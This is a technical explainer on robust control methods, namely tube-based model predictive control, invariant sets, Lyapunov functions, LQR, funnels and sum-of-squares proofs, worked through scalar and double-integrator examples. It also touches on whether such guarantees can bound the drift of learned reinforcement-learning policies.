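# Tubes and funnels in robust control, and whether they can bound the drift of learned policies

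## Background: disturbances, feedback and sets that a system never leaves

Robust control is the branch of control engineering for systems whose behaviour no model predicts exactly. For example, a small aeroplane flies into gusts that nobody forecast, or a chemical reactor receives feed of uneven quality. Tubes and funnels are two designs from this field that share the same approach. The engineer plans a path as if nothing would disturb the system, adds a correction that pulls the system back whenever it strays, and then proves that the real path stays inside a set of a certain size around the planned one. If the whole set is clear of obstacles, the system will avoid them too. The tube comes from model predictive control, a method that chemical plants and refineries took up in the 1980s, and the funnel comes from robot motion planning. More recently, researchers have tried to give the same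 kind of proof for neural networks that learned their behaviour by trial and error. In that case no engineer wrote the control rule, and there may be no equation for the system either.

### State, policy and drift

The *state* of a system, x, is the list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment, such as position and speed. The *input* or *action*, u, is the part that can be chosen, such as a rudder angle or a valve setting. A *policy*, which control engineers usually call a controller, is a rule that maps the state to an action. An autopilot is an example. The system and its policy running together form the *closed loop*, in which each action changes the state on which the next action depends. The *disturbance*, w, is everything else that changes the state. The designer does not know w in advance, only that it lies in some set W.

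Setting w to zero in the model gives the *nominal trajectory*, with states z and inputs v. The real state x deviates from it by e = x − z, and the size of e is the *drift*. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (Majumdar and Tedrake, 2017) gives the example of an aeroplane that a heavy cross-wind blows off its planned path, even though the plan itself may have been safe.

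Reinforcement learning is one way to obtain a policy without deriving it from equations. A designer lets a program try actions, scores the results with a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy (now usually a neural network) to raise the total reward. The trained policy acts on observations of the state, which can be wrong. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2020) names measurement errors and noise chosen by an adversary as two causes, and notes that either can mislead the agent into a poor action. In the formal model of *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), the perturbation changes what the agent observes but not the true state, which is affected one step later, when the agent takes the wrong action.

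### A system with one number

Most of the ideas fit into a system whose state is a single number:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

Here x⁺ is the state one step later. Without control, the system is unstable, since any distance from 0 grows by a fifth at every step. Suppose the plan is to stay at 0, so that z = 0 and v = 0, and the policy just applies the planned input, u = 0. A constant push of w = 0.1 takes the state from 0 to 0.1, then 0.22, and after n steps to 0.5(1.2ⁿ − 1), which is about 18.7 after 20 steps. The pushes account for only 2 of that, and the rest comes from the system amplifying earlier errors.

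With the feedback policy u = −0.7x, the closed loop becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + w. The same constant push now takes the state to 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, approaching 0.2 but never exceeding it. No other sequence of pushes of at most 0.1 can take the state past 0.2 either. If |x| ≤ 0.2, then |0.5x| ≤ 0.1, and the push adds at most 0.1, so the next state also satisfies |x⁺| ≤ 0.2.

The same bound holds around a plan that moves. Let the nominal state follow z⁺ = 1.2z + v, and let the real input be the planned one plus a correction, u = v − 0.7(x − z). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

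e⁺ = 0.5e + w.

Both z and v have dropped out, so a system that starts on the plan stays within 0.2 of it, whatever the plan is. The engineer can therefore choose the correction once and plan afterwards. The correction term is called the *ancillary feedback*.

An example in Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl's *Model Predictive Control* (2017) shows how much of this is due to feedback alone. For the system x⁺ = x + u + w with |w| ≤ 1, it compares the best three-step plan from x = 1 with the optimal policy, both computed assuming w = 0. Without disturbances, the two produce identical paths. With disturbances, the runs with the largest upward and largest downward pushes end 6 apart under the fixed plan and 3.4 apart under the policy. Over N steps, the gap is 2N under the plan but levels off at about 3.24 under the policy. The policy keeps the gap smaller merely because it responds to the current state.

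### Robust positively invariant sets

The interval [−0.2, 0.2] is an example of a *robust positively invariant set*, a set that the closed loop never leaves after entering it, whatever the disturbance does within W. In *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, Raković and Mayne (2005) define a set Ω as robust positively invariant for a linear system x⁺ = Ax + w if Ax + w lies in Ω for every x in Ω and every w in W. They also require Ω to respect the limits on the state. The interval [−1, 1] also qualifies, because 0.5 + 0.1 is less than 1, but [−0.1, 0.1] does not, because a state of 0.1 can move to 0.15. The smallest interval that qualifies is [−0.2, 0.2], and engineers want a small set because it leaves more room for the plan.

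The number 0.2 depends on a model, a bound on the disturbance, and a feedback that shrinks errors. We next look at what happens when each of these fails.

With a weak correction, u = −0.1x, the factor in front of e is 1.1 and the drift has no bound. With u = −0.3x the factor is 0.9, so errors shrink, but the bound is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, five times as wide as before. A policy can therefore push in the right direction at every step and still fail to keep the state near the plan.

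If the disturbance w can reach 0.2, the bound doubles to 0.4, and the state is no longer guaranteed to stay in the old interval. Rawlings and colleagues warn that their robust controllers may fail when the real disturbance exceeds the assumed one. If w has no bound, no design can keep the state within fixed limits for every disturbance sequence, so engineers settle for keeping it there with a stated probability.

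The model is easier to overlook because it appears only as the coefficient 1.2. If the true coefficient is 1.8, the correction −0.7x leaves a factor of 1.1 and the state diverges, although the calculation still gives a drift bound of 0.2. Smaller errors are tolerable if they can be bounded. *Joint Synthesis of Trajectory and Controlled Invariant Funnel for Discrete-time Systems* (Kim, Elango and Açıkmeşe, 2022) lets the signal w stand for outside disturbances or model mismatch, and the same method works here. A true coefficient of 1.25 adds a disturbance of 0.05x, which is at most 0.05 as long as |x| ≤ 1. The disturbance bound rises to 0.15 and the drift bound to 0.3, but the method still requires an equation for x⁺.

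### Adding and subtracting sets

When the state has more than one number, regions replace intervals, and two set operations replace interval arithmetic. The *Minkowski sum* A ⊕ B contains every sum a + b with a in A and b in B, so [−1, 1] ⊕ [−0.2, 0.2] = [−1.2, 1.2]. The *Pontryagin difference* A ⊖ B contains every point that stays in A no matter which member of B is added to it, so [−1, 1] ⊖ [−0.2, 0.2] = [−0.8, 0.8].

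For a linear system x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w with ancillary feedback K(x − z), the deviation e = x − z obeys e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w. A set E is robust positively invariant when (A + BK)E ⊕ W ⊆ E, which means that a deviation starting in E stays in E for every disturbance in W. The smallest such set is the sum of the remaining effects of all past disturbances. In the example, this is W ⊕ 0.5W ⊕ 0.25W ⊕ …, which has half-width 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2.

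*Constraint tightening* uses the difference to set stricter limits for the plan, which leaves room for the drift and its correction. If the true state must satisfy |x| ≤ 1, a plan that keeps |z| ≤ 0.8 is safe because the drift is at most 0.2. The correction can be as large as 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so an input limit of |u| ≤ 1 leaves |v| ≤ 0.86 for the plan. If the state limit is |x| ≤ 0.1, the tightened set is empty and the method correctly yields no plan.

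### Lyapunov functions

Simulation cannot establish invariance, since there are infinitely many disturbance sequences to try. A *Lyapunov function* replaces the simulations with an inequality. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) introduces the idea with a damped pendulum. The pendulum's motion has no closed-form expression, but damping reduces its energy whenever it moves. It stops only for an instant at the end of a swing and can stay still only at an equilibrium, so it must settle towards one. A Lyapunov function V generalises the energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls along every path of the closed loop. A path that starts in the *sublevel set* where V(x) ≤ ρ cannot leave, because V would have to rise, so every such level ρ gives an invariant set.

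In the scalar example, take V(e) = e². Without the disturbance w, V drops to a quarter of its value at each step. With w, the size of the next deviation is at most 0.5|e| + 0.1, which is less than |e| only when |e| exceeds 0.2. V therefore still decreases when e is outside the interval [−0.2, 0.2], but may increase when e is inside it. The smallest ρ for which the set V(e) ≤ ρ is invariant is 0.04.

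For nonlinear systems, the level can be too high as well as too low. One of Tedrake's examples is a continuous-time system whose state x changes at the rate −x + x³ + α, where α is an unknown number between −1/4 and 1/4. With V = x²/2, the set V ≤ 1/3 is invariant for every α. The set V < 1/32 is not, because near the centre α can outweigh the −x term. Around |x| = 1, the x³ term cancels the −x term, so sets that extend that far are not invariant either. Much of the work in computing a funnel is finding levels that avoid both problems.

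### Choosing the feedback: LQR and MPC

A standard way to choose a gain, such as the −0.7 used so far, is the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR), the linear feedback that minimises a quadratic cost for a linear model. The cost combines a penalty for being off target with a penalty for effort. For x⁺ = 1.2x + u and a cost of x² + u² summed over all future steps, the best rule is u ≈ −0.79x, which multiplies x by about 0.41 at each undisturbed step and gives a drift bound of about 0.17. Raising the weight on u² from 1 to 25/14, or about 1.8, gives exactly u = −0.7x. The calculation also produces a Lyapunov function, the total future cost from state x, which is 2.5x² with this weight and falls at every undisturbed step. For a robot following a curved path, engineers linearise the model at each point of the path and get a gain that changes with time, the time-varying LQR.

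*Model predictive control* (MPC) accounts for limits on the state and the input, which LQR ignores. At each step the controller optimises a plan over a finite horizon, subject to those limits, and applies only the first action. It then measures the new state and plans again. In the textbook system x⁺ = x + u + w, the best three-step plan from x = 1 is −0.62, −0.23, −0.08. The controller applies −0.62, which would bring the state to 0.38 if there were no disturbance. If a disturbance of w = 1 brings it to 1.38 instead, the next plan starts with −0.85 rather than the −0.23 from the old plan.

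Replanning is a form of feedback, but it does not by itself guarantee stability under disturbances. Rawlings and colleagues reproduce Teel's example of a two-dimensional system that settles at the origin from every starting point under MPC, but that an arbitrarily small constant disturbance makes unstable. One remedy is to optimise over policies instead of sequences of actions, so that the plan already contains a response to every disturbance. Rawlings and colleagues call the resulting problem vastly more complex, because each policy in the sequence is a whole function. Tubes are a compromise in which the engineer fixes a simple ancillary feedback beforehand and the optimiser chooses only the nominal trajectory, which takes little more computation than ordinary MPC.

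### Tubes and funnels

A *tube* is a sequence of sets, centred on the nominal trajectory, that provably contains the true state at every step. In the controller of Raković and Mayne, each set is the current nominal state z plus a fixed cross-section E, written z ⊕ E, and the controller recomputes only the nominal trajectory at every step. Kim and colleagues observe that most work on robust MPC computes the feedback gain or the set beforehand to keep the online problem fast enough.

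A *funnel* is specific to one manoeuvre. Jaffar (2026), in *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming*, defines it as a time-varying set around a nominal trajectory such that every closed-loop path that starts in its *inlet* stays inside until it leaves through its *outlet*. The trajectory, feedback and set are usually computed offline. Majumdar and Tedrake build a library of funnels before the flight, and the aeroplane selects and chains them once it can detect the obstacles.

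Suppose the state of the scalar system may start as far as 1 from the plan. The half-width of the set of possible deviations follows r⁺ = 0.5r + 0.1, which gives 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25. These sets form a funnel with inlet [−1, 1] and, four steps later, outlet [−0.25, 0.25]. A tube with the fixed cross-section [−0.2, 0.2] around z = 0 would not contain the starting state x = 1. The tube controller can instead start the nominal trajectory at z = 0.8, so that x lies within the cross-section, and steer z to 0 from there.

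The literature does not always distinguish tubes from funnels. *Optimization-based Constrained Funnel Synthesis for Systems with Lipschitz Nonlinearities* (Kim, Elango and colleagues, 2023) treats the two terms as synonyms. The tube MPC in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) replans from the current state, and its tube has a cross-section that varies in time, as a funnel's does.

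## 1971–2005: tube-based model predictive control for linear systems

Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) introduced the first tubes in control theory in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*. The designer prescribes a set of acceptable states for every time step, rather than building the tube around a planned trajectory, and the problem is to find a feedback policy that keeps the state inside each set. They had chemical plants and spacecraft re-entry in mind. The usual approach at the time was to model disturbances as random and minimise an average cost. Bertsekas and Rhodes assumed only that each disturbance lies in a known bounded set, and they required the policy to succeed under the worst combination of disturbances. In effect, the controller plays against an opponent, "Nature", who sees each input before choosing the next disturbance.

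Their solution works backwards from the last step. It shrinks the last target set by W, which leaves the states the controller can safely aim for. It then finds every state from which some permitted input reaches the shrunken set, and keeps those that also lie in the target set one step earlier. It repeats this with the resulting set for each earlier step. For the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.1 from the previous section, suppose that |u| ≤ 0.2 and every target set is [−1, 1]. To finish in [−1, 1], the controller must aim inside [−0.9, 0.9], which it can do from |x| ≤ (0.9 + 0.2)/1.2 ≈ 0.917. One step earlier the limit is 0.847, then 0.789, and it approaches 0.5 as the horizon grows. At x = 0.5, the largest correction (u = −0.2) and the worst disturbance (w = 0.1) return the state to exactly 0.5.

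This answer is exact, because a policy guaranteed to satisfy the limits exists from every state inside the computed sets and from no state outside them. But the sets are hard to compute, and the controller needs them in advance for the whole horizon. For a linear system with polyhedral limits they are polyhedra, but for other shapes Bertsekas and Rhodes considered the exact calculation barely feasible. They proposed approximating the sets with ellipsoids, which has the further benefit of giving linear policies.

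Over the next three decades, control theorists studied how to find the largest set within given limits that a policy can make invariant, and the smallest invariant set that a given disturbance allows. Franco Blanchini surveyed this work in *Set invariance in control* (1999). The tube controllers that followed need a small invariant set for the cross-section of the tube and a large one for the region where the plan ends.

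### Why a fixed plan is too cautious and a free policy too complex

A standard test system is the *double integrator*, an object whose position x₁ changes with its speed x₂, and whose speed changes with the input. Raković and Mayne use this version:

x₁⁺ = x₁ + x₂ + u + w₁
x₂⁺ = x₂ + u + w₂

Each disturbance is at most 0.5 in size, and the limits are x₁ ≤ 1.85, x₂ ≤ 2 and |u| ≤ 2.4. Suppose a controller chooses a whole sequence of inputs in advance and requires every possible path to respect the limits. The uncertainty about the speed grows by 0.5 at every step. The uncertainty about the position grows faster, because each speed error keeps adding to it. After i steps, the position uncertainty is 0.25i(i + 1), which is 3 after three steps and 115.5 after 21, the horizon that Raković and Mayne chose. No plan that stays near the origin can meet the requirement, because the position uncertainty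 exceeds the limit of 1.85 after three steps.

Such a prediction is too pessimistic because it leaves out the controller's later corrections. Optimising over policies would include them, but the worst case then has to cover every disturbance sequence. For a linear system with convex limits and costs, it is enough to check the sequences made up of corners of W. Here W is a square, so 21 steps still give 4²¹ sequences, about 4.4 trillion. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004), in *Feedback min-max model predictive control*, judged such problems too demanding in general for practical use.

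### Fixing the feedback and planning the rest

The solution was to fix the feedback offline and optimise online only the input added to it. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, showed that if the optimisation is feasible at the start, suitably restricted constraints keep it feasible for every admissible disturbance. The state converges to the smallest robust invariant set.

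Chisci, Falugi and Zappa (2002), in *Receding-Horizon Control of Constrained Uncertain Linear Systems with Disturbances*, extended the approach to systems whose matrices also vary within known bounds. Their input is u = Kx + c, where K is the fixed gain and c is a free correction that the controller keeps as small as the constraints allow. They optimise for the nominal model and use the worst case only for the constraints, because they consider it unrealistic to tune a design to the worst system when the engineer knows which system is most likely. The constraints tighten with each prediction step because the uncertainty grows. For the one-number system with u = −0.7x + c and |x| ≤ 1, the nominal state must stay below 1, 0.9, 0.85, 0.825 and so on towards 0.8.

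Chisci and colleagues prove convergence by showing that the sum of the squared corrections in the current plan falls at each step by at least the square of the correction just applied. The sum cannot fall below zero, so the corrections must converge to zero, leaving only the linear feedback, which brings the state to the smallest invariant set. They also tried a weaker constraint, which requires only that the next state stay in a set from which control remains possible. It works from more starting states, but in one example the state oscillates permanently, so keeping the state in an invariant set does not guarantee that it settles.

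*Robust model predictive control using tubes* (Langson, Chryssochoos and colleagues, 2004) optimised the tube explicitly, with a time-varying, piecewise affine policy (linear plus a constant on each of several regions). The computation grows only linearly with the horizon. *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005) introduced the version that became standard, which uses a tube with a fixed cross-section and makes the starting point of the nominal trajectory a decision variable.

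### The algorithm

The real system, the nominal system and the policy are

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w,  z⁺ = Az + Bv,  u = v + K(x − z),

with x in X, u in U and w in W, so the deviation again obeys e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w. The designer carries out four steps offline:

1. Choose K so that every eigenvalue of A + BK is smaller than 1 in size, which makes deviations die out when there is no disturbance.
2. Find a robust positively invariant set E for the deviation, so that (A + BK)E ⊕ W ⊆ E.
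3. Tighten the limits to X̄ = X ⊖ E for the nominal state and Ū = U ⊖ KE for the nominal input, where KE is the set of corrections that deviations in E can produce.
4. Choose a terminal set Z_f inside X̄ and a simple nominal policy v = K_f z that keeps the nominal state in Z_f with inputs in Ū. Choose also a terminal cost V_f that falls under this policy by at least the running cost ℓ at each step.

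A plan that ends in Z_f always has a permitted continuation, so the terminal set makes a finite plan safe forever. LQR supplies both the terminal policy K_f and the terminal cost V_f(z), which is the total future LQR cost from z. When the plan ends in Z_f, the whole tube ends in Z_f ⊕ E. In *Set Robust Control Invariance for Linear Discrete Time Systems*, Raković and Mayne state the continuation requirement for sets instead of points. If the last cross-section of the tube is z ⊕ E with z in Z_f, a policy must exist that takes all of it into another cross-section z′ ⊕ E with z′ in Z_f. The steps above guarantee this because K_f keeps the centre in Z_f and K keeps the deviation in E.

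At every time step the controller measures x and solves the following problem for z₀ and v₀, …, v_{N−1}:

minimise ℓ(z₀, v₀) + … + ℓ(z_{N−1}, v_{N−1}) + V_f(z_N)

subject to z_{i+1} = Az_i + Bv_i, z_i in X̄, v_i in Ū, z_N in Z_f, and x in z₀ ⊕ E.

The controller applies u = v₀ + K(x − z₀) and discards the rest of the plan. With quadratic costs and polyhedral sets, the optimisation problem is a *quadratic programme*, for which fast and reliable solvers exist. Ordinary MPC solves almost the same problem with z₀ fixed at x. For the double integrator with 21 steps, the tube version has 23 unknowns instead of 21 and adds the inequalities that describe E.

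Because z₀ is free, the controller can take advantage of disturbances that push the state toward the origin. Suppose the one-number system is at x = 1, with K = −0.7, E = [−0.2, 0.2] and input limits wide enough to ignore. The permitted centre that minimises the objective is z₀ = 0.8. With the LQR rule v = −0.79z, the total input is about −0.77, the centre moves to 0.33 and the state moves to 0.43 + w. If w = 0.1, the state is 0.53 and the best new centre is still 0.33. If w = −0.1, the state is 0.33, and the controller can move the centre to 0.13 and plan from there. Once the state is within 0.2 of the origin, the best centre is 0 and the objective is zero.

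### Proof that the guarantees hold

If x − z₀ lies in E, then after one step the deviation from z₁ is (A + BK)(x − z₀) + w, which also lies in E by the choice of E, so the state stays in the tube. The state and input limits also hold, because x lies in X̄ ⊕ E ⊆ X and u lies in Ū ⊕ KE ⊆ U.

Recursive feasibility means that if the optimisation has a solution once, it has one at every later step, for every disturbance sequence in W. It holds because we can always build a feasible plan for the next step by dropping the first step of the current optimal plan and appending the terminal policy. The new plan starts at z₁, uses v₁, …, v_{N−1} and ends with K_f z_N. It is feasible because the new state x⁺ lies in z₁ ⊕ E by containment, the steps kept from the old plan already satisfied the tightened limits, and the appended step satisfies them and ends in Z_f by the choice of K_f.

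*Exponential convergence to E.* Let J(x) be the optimal cost at state x. The shifted plan saves the running cost ℓ(z₀, v₀) and adds the cost of one terminal step, which the fall in V_f covers. The optimal plan at x⁺ costs no more than the shifted one, so

J(x⁺) ≤ J(x) − ℓ(z₀, v₀).

Let d be the distance from x to E. Since x lies in z₀ ⊕ E, the length of z₀ is at least d, and the quadratic running cost is therefore at least c₁d² for some c₁ > 0. There is also an upper bound. Take the point of E nearest to x and use the difference between the two as a trial centre z₀. It has length d, and for small d it lies in Z_f, so J(x) ≤ c₂d² for some constant c₂. If the set of feasible states is bounded, a larger c₂ covers the rest of it. Together the bounds give

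J(x⁺) ≤ (1 − c₁/c₂) J(x).

The cost and the bound on d both shrink by at least a fixed factor per step. E plays the role of the origin in a problem without disturbances. The state approaches E exponentially and stays there once inside, but the proof doesn't establish where in E it will be.

The last argument would fail if z₀ were forced to equal x, because J would then be positive at every state except the origin, and a disturbance could raise it again after the state had reached E. According to the review of Mayne, Seron and Raković's paper, their results depend on linearity and do not carry over easily to nonlinear systems. z and v drop out of the equation for e only because the dynamics are linear, and researchers later had to let the tube vary in size for nonlinear models.

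### The smallest invariant set and how to approximate it

For a given K, the smallest possible E is the sum of the remaining effects of all past disturbances, which is an infinite Minkowski sum:

E_∞ = W ⊕ A_K W ⊕ A_K² W ⊕ …, with A_K = A + BK.

Multiplying the sum by A_K moves every term one place along, and adding W fills the empty first place, so A_K E_∞ ⊕ W = E_∞ and the set is invariant. It is also the smallest closed invariant set. If the deviation starts in another closed invariant set Ω, it stays there under all disturbances in W. The influence of the starting point vanishes over time, so suitable disturbances can bring the deviation as close as desired to any point of E_∞. Because Ω is closed, it must contain E_∞.

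The sum has infinitely many terms, and Raković and Mayne note that an explicit description is generally impossible. One exception is when the gain makes some power of A_K zero. Stopping the sum early gives a set that is too small. In the one-number example, the first two terms give [−0.15, 0.15], but a push of 0.1 can take a deviation in that interval to 0.175.

Raković, Kerrigan and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set*, solved the problem by stopping early and then enlarging the result. Choose a number of terms s and a factor ζ < 1 such that A_K^s W ⊆ ζW, which means that after s steps a disturbance has shrunk to at most a fraction ζ of its original size. Let F_s be the sum of the first s terms. The set F_s/(1 − ζ) is then invariant. To see this, write λ for 1/(1 − ζ). Applying A_K to λF_s and adding W gives

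λ(A_K W ⊕ … ⊕ A_K^{s−1} W) ⊕ λA_K^s W ⊕ W.

The last two terms lie in λζW ⊕ W, which equals (λζ + 1)W because W is convex. Since λζ + 1 = λ, the whole expression lies in λF_s, as required. Increasing s allows a smaller ζ, so the designer can make the approximation as tight as desired, but it also gives the set more faces.

The LQR gain for the double integrator, with equal weights on position, speed and input, is about K = (−0.42, −0.82). The approximate set extends 2.05 from the centre in position with s = 1, 1.40 with s = 3, 1.23 with s = 5 and 1.19 with s = 8. The last value agrees with the exact set to two decimals. A few terms are enough here because the effects of disturbances decay quickly in the closed loop. A gain that leaves an eigenvalue near 1 would require many more terms.

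### What robustness costs in the double-integrator example

A piecewise affine law can replace the linear correction K(x − z) in the algorithm. *Optimized Robust Control Invariant Sets for Constrained Linear Discrete-Time Systems*, by Raković, Mayne and colleagues, introduced a way to optimise the invariant set itself, and Raković and Mayne apply it to the tube. The designer uses a linear programme to choose how the input responds to a single disturbance over the following k steps. The disturbance's effect must be exactly zero at the end, and the programme finds the responses that take the smallest share of the state and input limits. Online, the controller computes the smallest sequence of past disturbances that would explain the present deviation and applies the corresponding responses.

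To check that E is invariant, let D_i be the matrix that maps a disturbance to its effect i steps later, and M_i the matrix that maps it to the input response at that time. Then D₀ is the identity and D_{i+1} = AD_i + BM_i. The set E is the sum of the sets D_iW for i from 0 to k − 1. After one step, the matrix multiplying each past disturbance changes from D_i to D_{i+1}, the oldest disturbance drops out because D_k = 0, and a new one enters multiplied by D₀. The deviation is still a sum of the same form, so it remains in E.

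For their example, Raković and Mayne allow k = 5 steps. An input of −0.5 removes a speed disturbance of 0.5 in one step. Removing a position disturbance of 0.5 takes four steps, with inputs of about −0.19, 0, 0.08 and 0.12. The deviation in position and speed goes from (0.5, 0) to (0.31, −0.19), (0.12, −0.19), (0, −0.12) and finally (0, 0). The total deviation is largest when the effects of past disturbances all add up in the same direction. The position can then deviate by 0.5 + 0.31 + 0.12, or 0.925 before rounding. The speed can deviate by 1.0, half of it from old position disturbances and half from the latest speed disturbance. The correction can require an input of up to 0.883.

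The plan must therefore satisfy z₁ ≤ 0.925, z₂ ≤ 1.0 and |v| ≤ 1.517. The margins take up half of the permitted position, half of the permitted speed and 37% of the input. A margin of 0.5 in each coordinate is unavoidable because no controller can cancel a disturbance before it acts. The rest is needed because the controller corrects gradually with a limited input. Raković and Mayne simulate a run from position 0.5 with speed −8.5. With the full input of 2.4, a plan could bring that speed to zero in four steps. The tube controller's plan needs at least five, even if it starts from the slowest speed that the cross-section allows.

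The same calculation for two linear gains shows how much the choice of feedback matters:

| Feedback | Largest deviation in position | Largest deviation in speed | Largest correction | Limits left for z₁, z₂ and \|v\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised law of Raković and Mayne | 0.925 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.925, 1.00, 1.52 |
| LQR gain, K = (−0.42, −0.82) | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.66, 0.82, 1.41 |
| Stronger gain, K = (−1.17, −1.03) | 0.65 | 1.30 | 2.10 | 1.20, 0.70, 0.30 |

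The LQR gain, which minimises a quadratic cost rather than the worst deviation, is worse than the optimised law in every column. The stronger gain holds the position more tightly, but it reserves so much input for corrections that little is left for steering the plan. The comparison supports Raković and Mayne's claim that their piecewise affine law gives a smaller cross-section than earlier schemes, although one example cannot show how large the advantage usually is.

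Tightening does not always reduce the set of states that the controller can handle. In the one-number system with |u| ≤ 0.2, the correction −0.7e needs up to 0.14, which leaves |v| ≤ 0.06 for the plan. An input of that size can bring the nominal state back from anywhere below 0.3. Adding the half-width of the tube gives 0.5, the same limit that the backward recursion of Bertsekas and Rhodes gives for any policy. In higher dimensions there is usually a gap between the two limits. Chisci and colleagues point out that the states they can handle with corrections planned in advance are only a subset of those that a fully general feedback could handle.

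### When W or E is wrong

The proofs assume at every step that w lies in W, so they fail if W is too small. Suppose the double integrator's plan has brought the nominal position to its limit of 0.925. With disturbances of at most 0.5, the true position can reach at most 1.85. If one position disturbance is 0.6, the true position can reach 1.95. If it does, it breaks the limit on the true position, and the optimisation has no solution because every permitted tube lies within the limits and so cannot contain the current state. The controller then has no input to apply unless the engineer has added a fallback.

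Away from the limits, a disturbance larger than the assumed bound is less serious because the controller can choose z₀. The state leaves the old tube, but the controller can usually place a new one around it and continue. The cost is no longer guaranteed to fall, however, so the state may not converge to E. If such disturbances keep coming, E is too small to contain the true deviations, and the tightened limits don't leave enough room for them.

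The opposite problem arises when E does not fit inside the constraints. Chisci and colleagues explicitly assume that the smallest invariant set lies within the state limits and that the corrections it requires lie within the input limits. In the double-integrator example, the cross-section grows in proportion to the disturbance bound. With the optimised responses, the tightened limits on position and speed both reach zero when the bound is 1.0, twice the value in the example. Above that, the tightened set no longer contains the origin, and the controller cannot guarantee that the system will stay there. With the LQR gain, this already happens at about 0.77, so a failure to fit may be due to the gain rather than the system.

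An engineer discovers this second problem during design, when the tightened set is empty or excludes the target. A disturbance bound that is too small passes every offline check, so the engineer discovers it only when the real system encounters a disturbance outside W.

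## 1985–2010: funnels and the LQR-trees algorithm

The tubes described so far require linear dynamics, which most robots do not have. The torque that gravity exerts on a pendulum is proportional to the sine of its angle, so a correction that returns it to upright from 10 degrees away may fail from 60. Roboticists therefore accepted guarantees that hold only near one manoeuvre, and looked for a way to combine them.

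### From mechanical funnels to chained controllers

Mason (1985), in *The Mechanics of Manipulation*, pointed out that many robot operations use mechanics to remove uncertainty about an object's position, without sensors. Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, gave the example of tilting a tray. For some objects, a sequence of tilts leaves the object in a known orientation, whatever orientation it started in. They wrote a planner that finds such sequences from a simple model of sliding, and tested the sequences on a tray attached to an industrial robot, where they sometimes worked. Mason compared such operations to a funnel, because sand poured in anywhere at the top comes out at the same place. Roboticists still use the term in this sense. *Robust Peg-in-Hole Assembly* (2025), for example, describes its insertion system as a composition of funnels that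 progressively remove errors in perception and movement.

*Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek, 1999) extended the metaphor to robots with sensors and motors. A Lyapunov function plotted as height above the state space looks like a funnel with its lowest point at the goal, and every closed-loop path runs downhill. The mouth of the funnel is the controller's *domain*, the set of states from which the controller reaches its goal.

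Their rule for joining funnels is that one controller *prepares* another if the first one's goal lies in the second one's domain. For example, a funnel that ends in [−0.25, 0.25] can lead into any funnel whose inlet contains that interval. The designer starts a list with a controller that reaches the final goal, adds the controllers that prepare it, then those that prepare them, and so on. At run time the robot uses the first controller in the list whose domain contains the current state. Each controller brings the state into the domain of one earlier in the list, so the state must eventually reach the final goal. If every domain is invariant and none touches an obstacle, the state never hits an obstacle.

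Burridge and colleagues tested this on a robot arm with a flat paddle. The arm had to catch a thrown ping-pong ball, bat it over a beam that divided the workspace, and bring it to rest at a chosen spot on the paddle. No single controller could do all of this, so they used 11, most of them copies of one juggling rule aimed at different points.

Finding the domains was hard. The juggling rule gave no formula for how one bounce leads to the next, and Lyapunov functions from the linearised dynamics gave domains much smaller than the region the robot could actually handle. Burridge and colleagues instead guessed an ellipsoid of ball positions and velocities, simulated one bounce from it, and checked whether the results landed back inside. If not, they adjusted the ellipsoid by hand and tried again. They acknowledged that their plots of a few slices did not prove invariance. For the jump over the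 beam, the simulator was too inaccurate, so they fitted the ellipsoids to measured bounces.

With the ball introduced carefully, the robot completed 49 of 60 trials. It lost the ball five times at the beam and six times while bringing it to rest. The chain of controllers was correct in theory, so these failures came from differences between the model and the real robot. Noise sometimes carried the ball out of all the domains, even though they were invariant in the model. Burridge and colleagues then added backup controllers whose domains they could not show to be invariant, and made the catching controller's domain smaller. With these changes the robot completed 57 of 60 trials. In a third experiment, with wild throws, it completed only 23 of 60, mostly because the arm could not reach the ball in time. It handled 23 of the 25 balls that landed near the paddle.

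The approach then made little progress for a decade. In *LQR-Trees*, Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues (2009) attribute this to how hard it is to compute the mouth of a funnel for a nonlinear system, or to find it by trial and error. They write that, apart from the juggling robot, researchers had mostly applied the idea to systems without dynamics. Their own algorithm, published in a journal in 2010, computes the mouths automatically.

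### Sum-of-squares programming

The computation depends on proving that a polynomial is never negative. Take

p(x) = x⁴ − 2x³ + 2x² − 2x + 1.

Writing p as p(x) = (x² − x)² + (x − 1)² proves that it is never negative, since a sum of squares cannot be negative. Evaluating p at many points can suggest this but cannot prove it.

*Sum-of-squares (SOS) programming* finds such forms by computer. It writes p = mᵀPm, where m = (1, x, x²) lists the basic terms and P is an unknown symmetric matrix. Matching the coefficients gives linear equations for the entries of P, and p is a sum of squares if some solution P has no negative eigenvalues. Here the matrix with rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1) works, with eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. The search for P is a *semidefinite programme*, a kind of convex optimisation problem that solvers handle reliably. Some coefficients of p can also be unknown, as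 long as they enter linearly, and the solver then chooses them together with P.

If V and the dynamics are polynomials, the rate of change of V is a polynomial too, so the same method can check a Lyapunov function. However, V usually falls only in a region around the goal, while an SOS proof covers all states. A *multiplier* restricts the proof to the region. To show that V̇ ≤ 0 wherever V ≤ ρ, the solver looks for a polynomial λ such that

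λ and −V̇ + λ(V − ρ) are both sums of squares.

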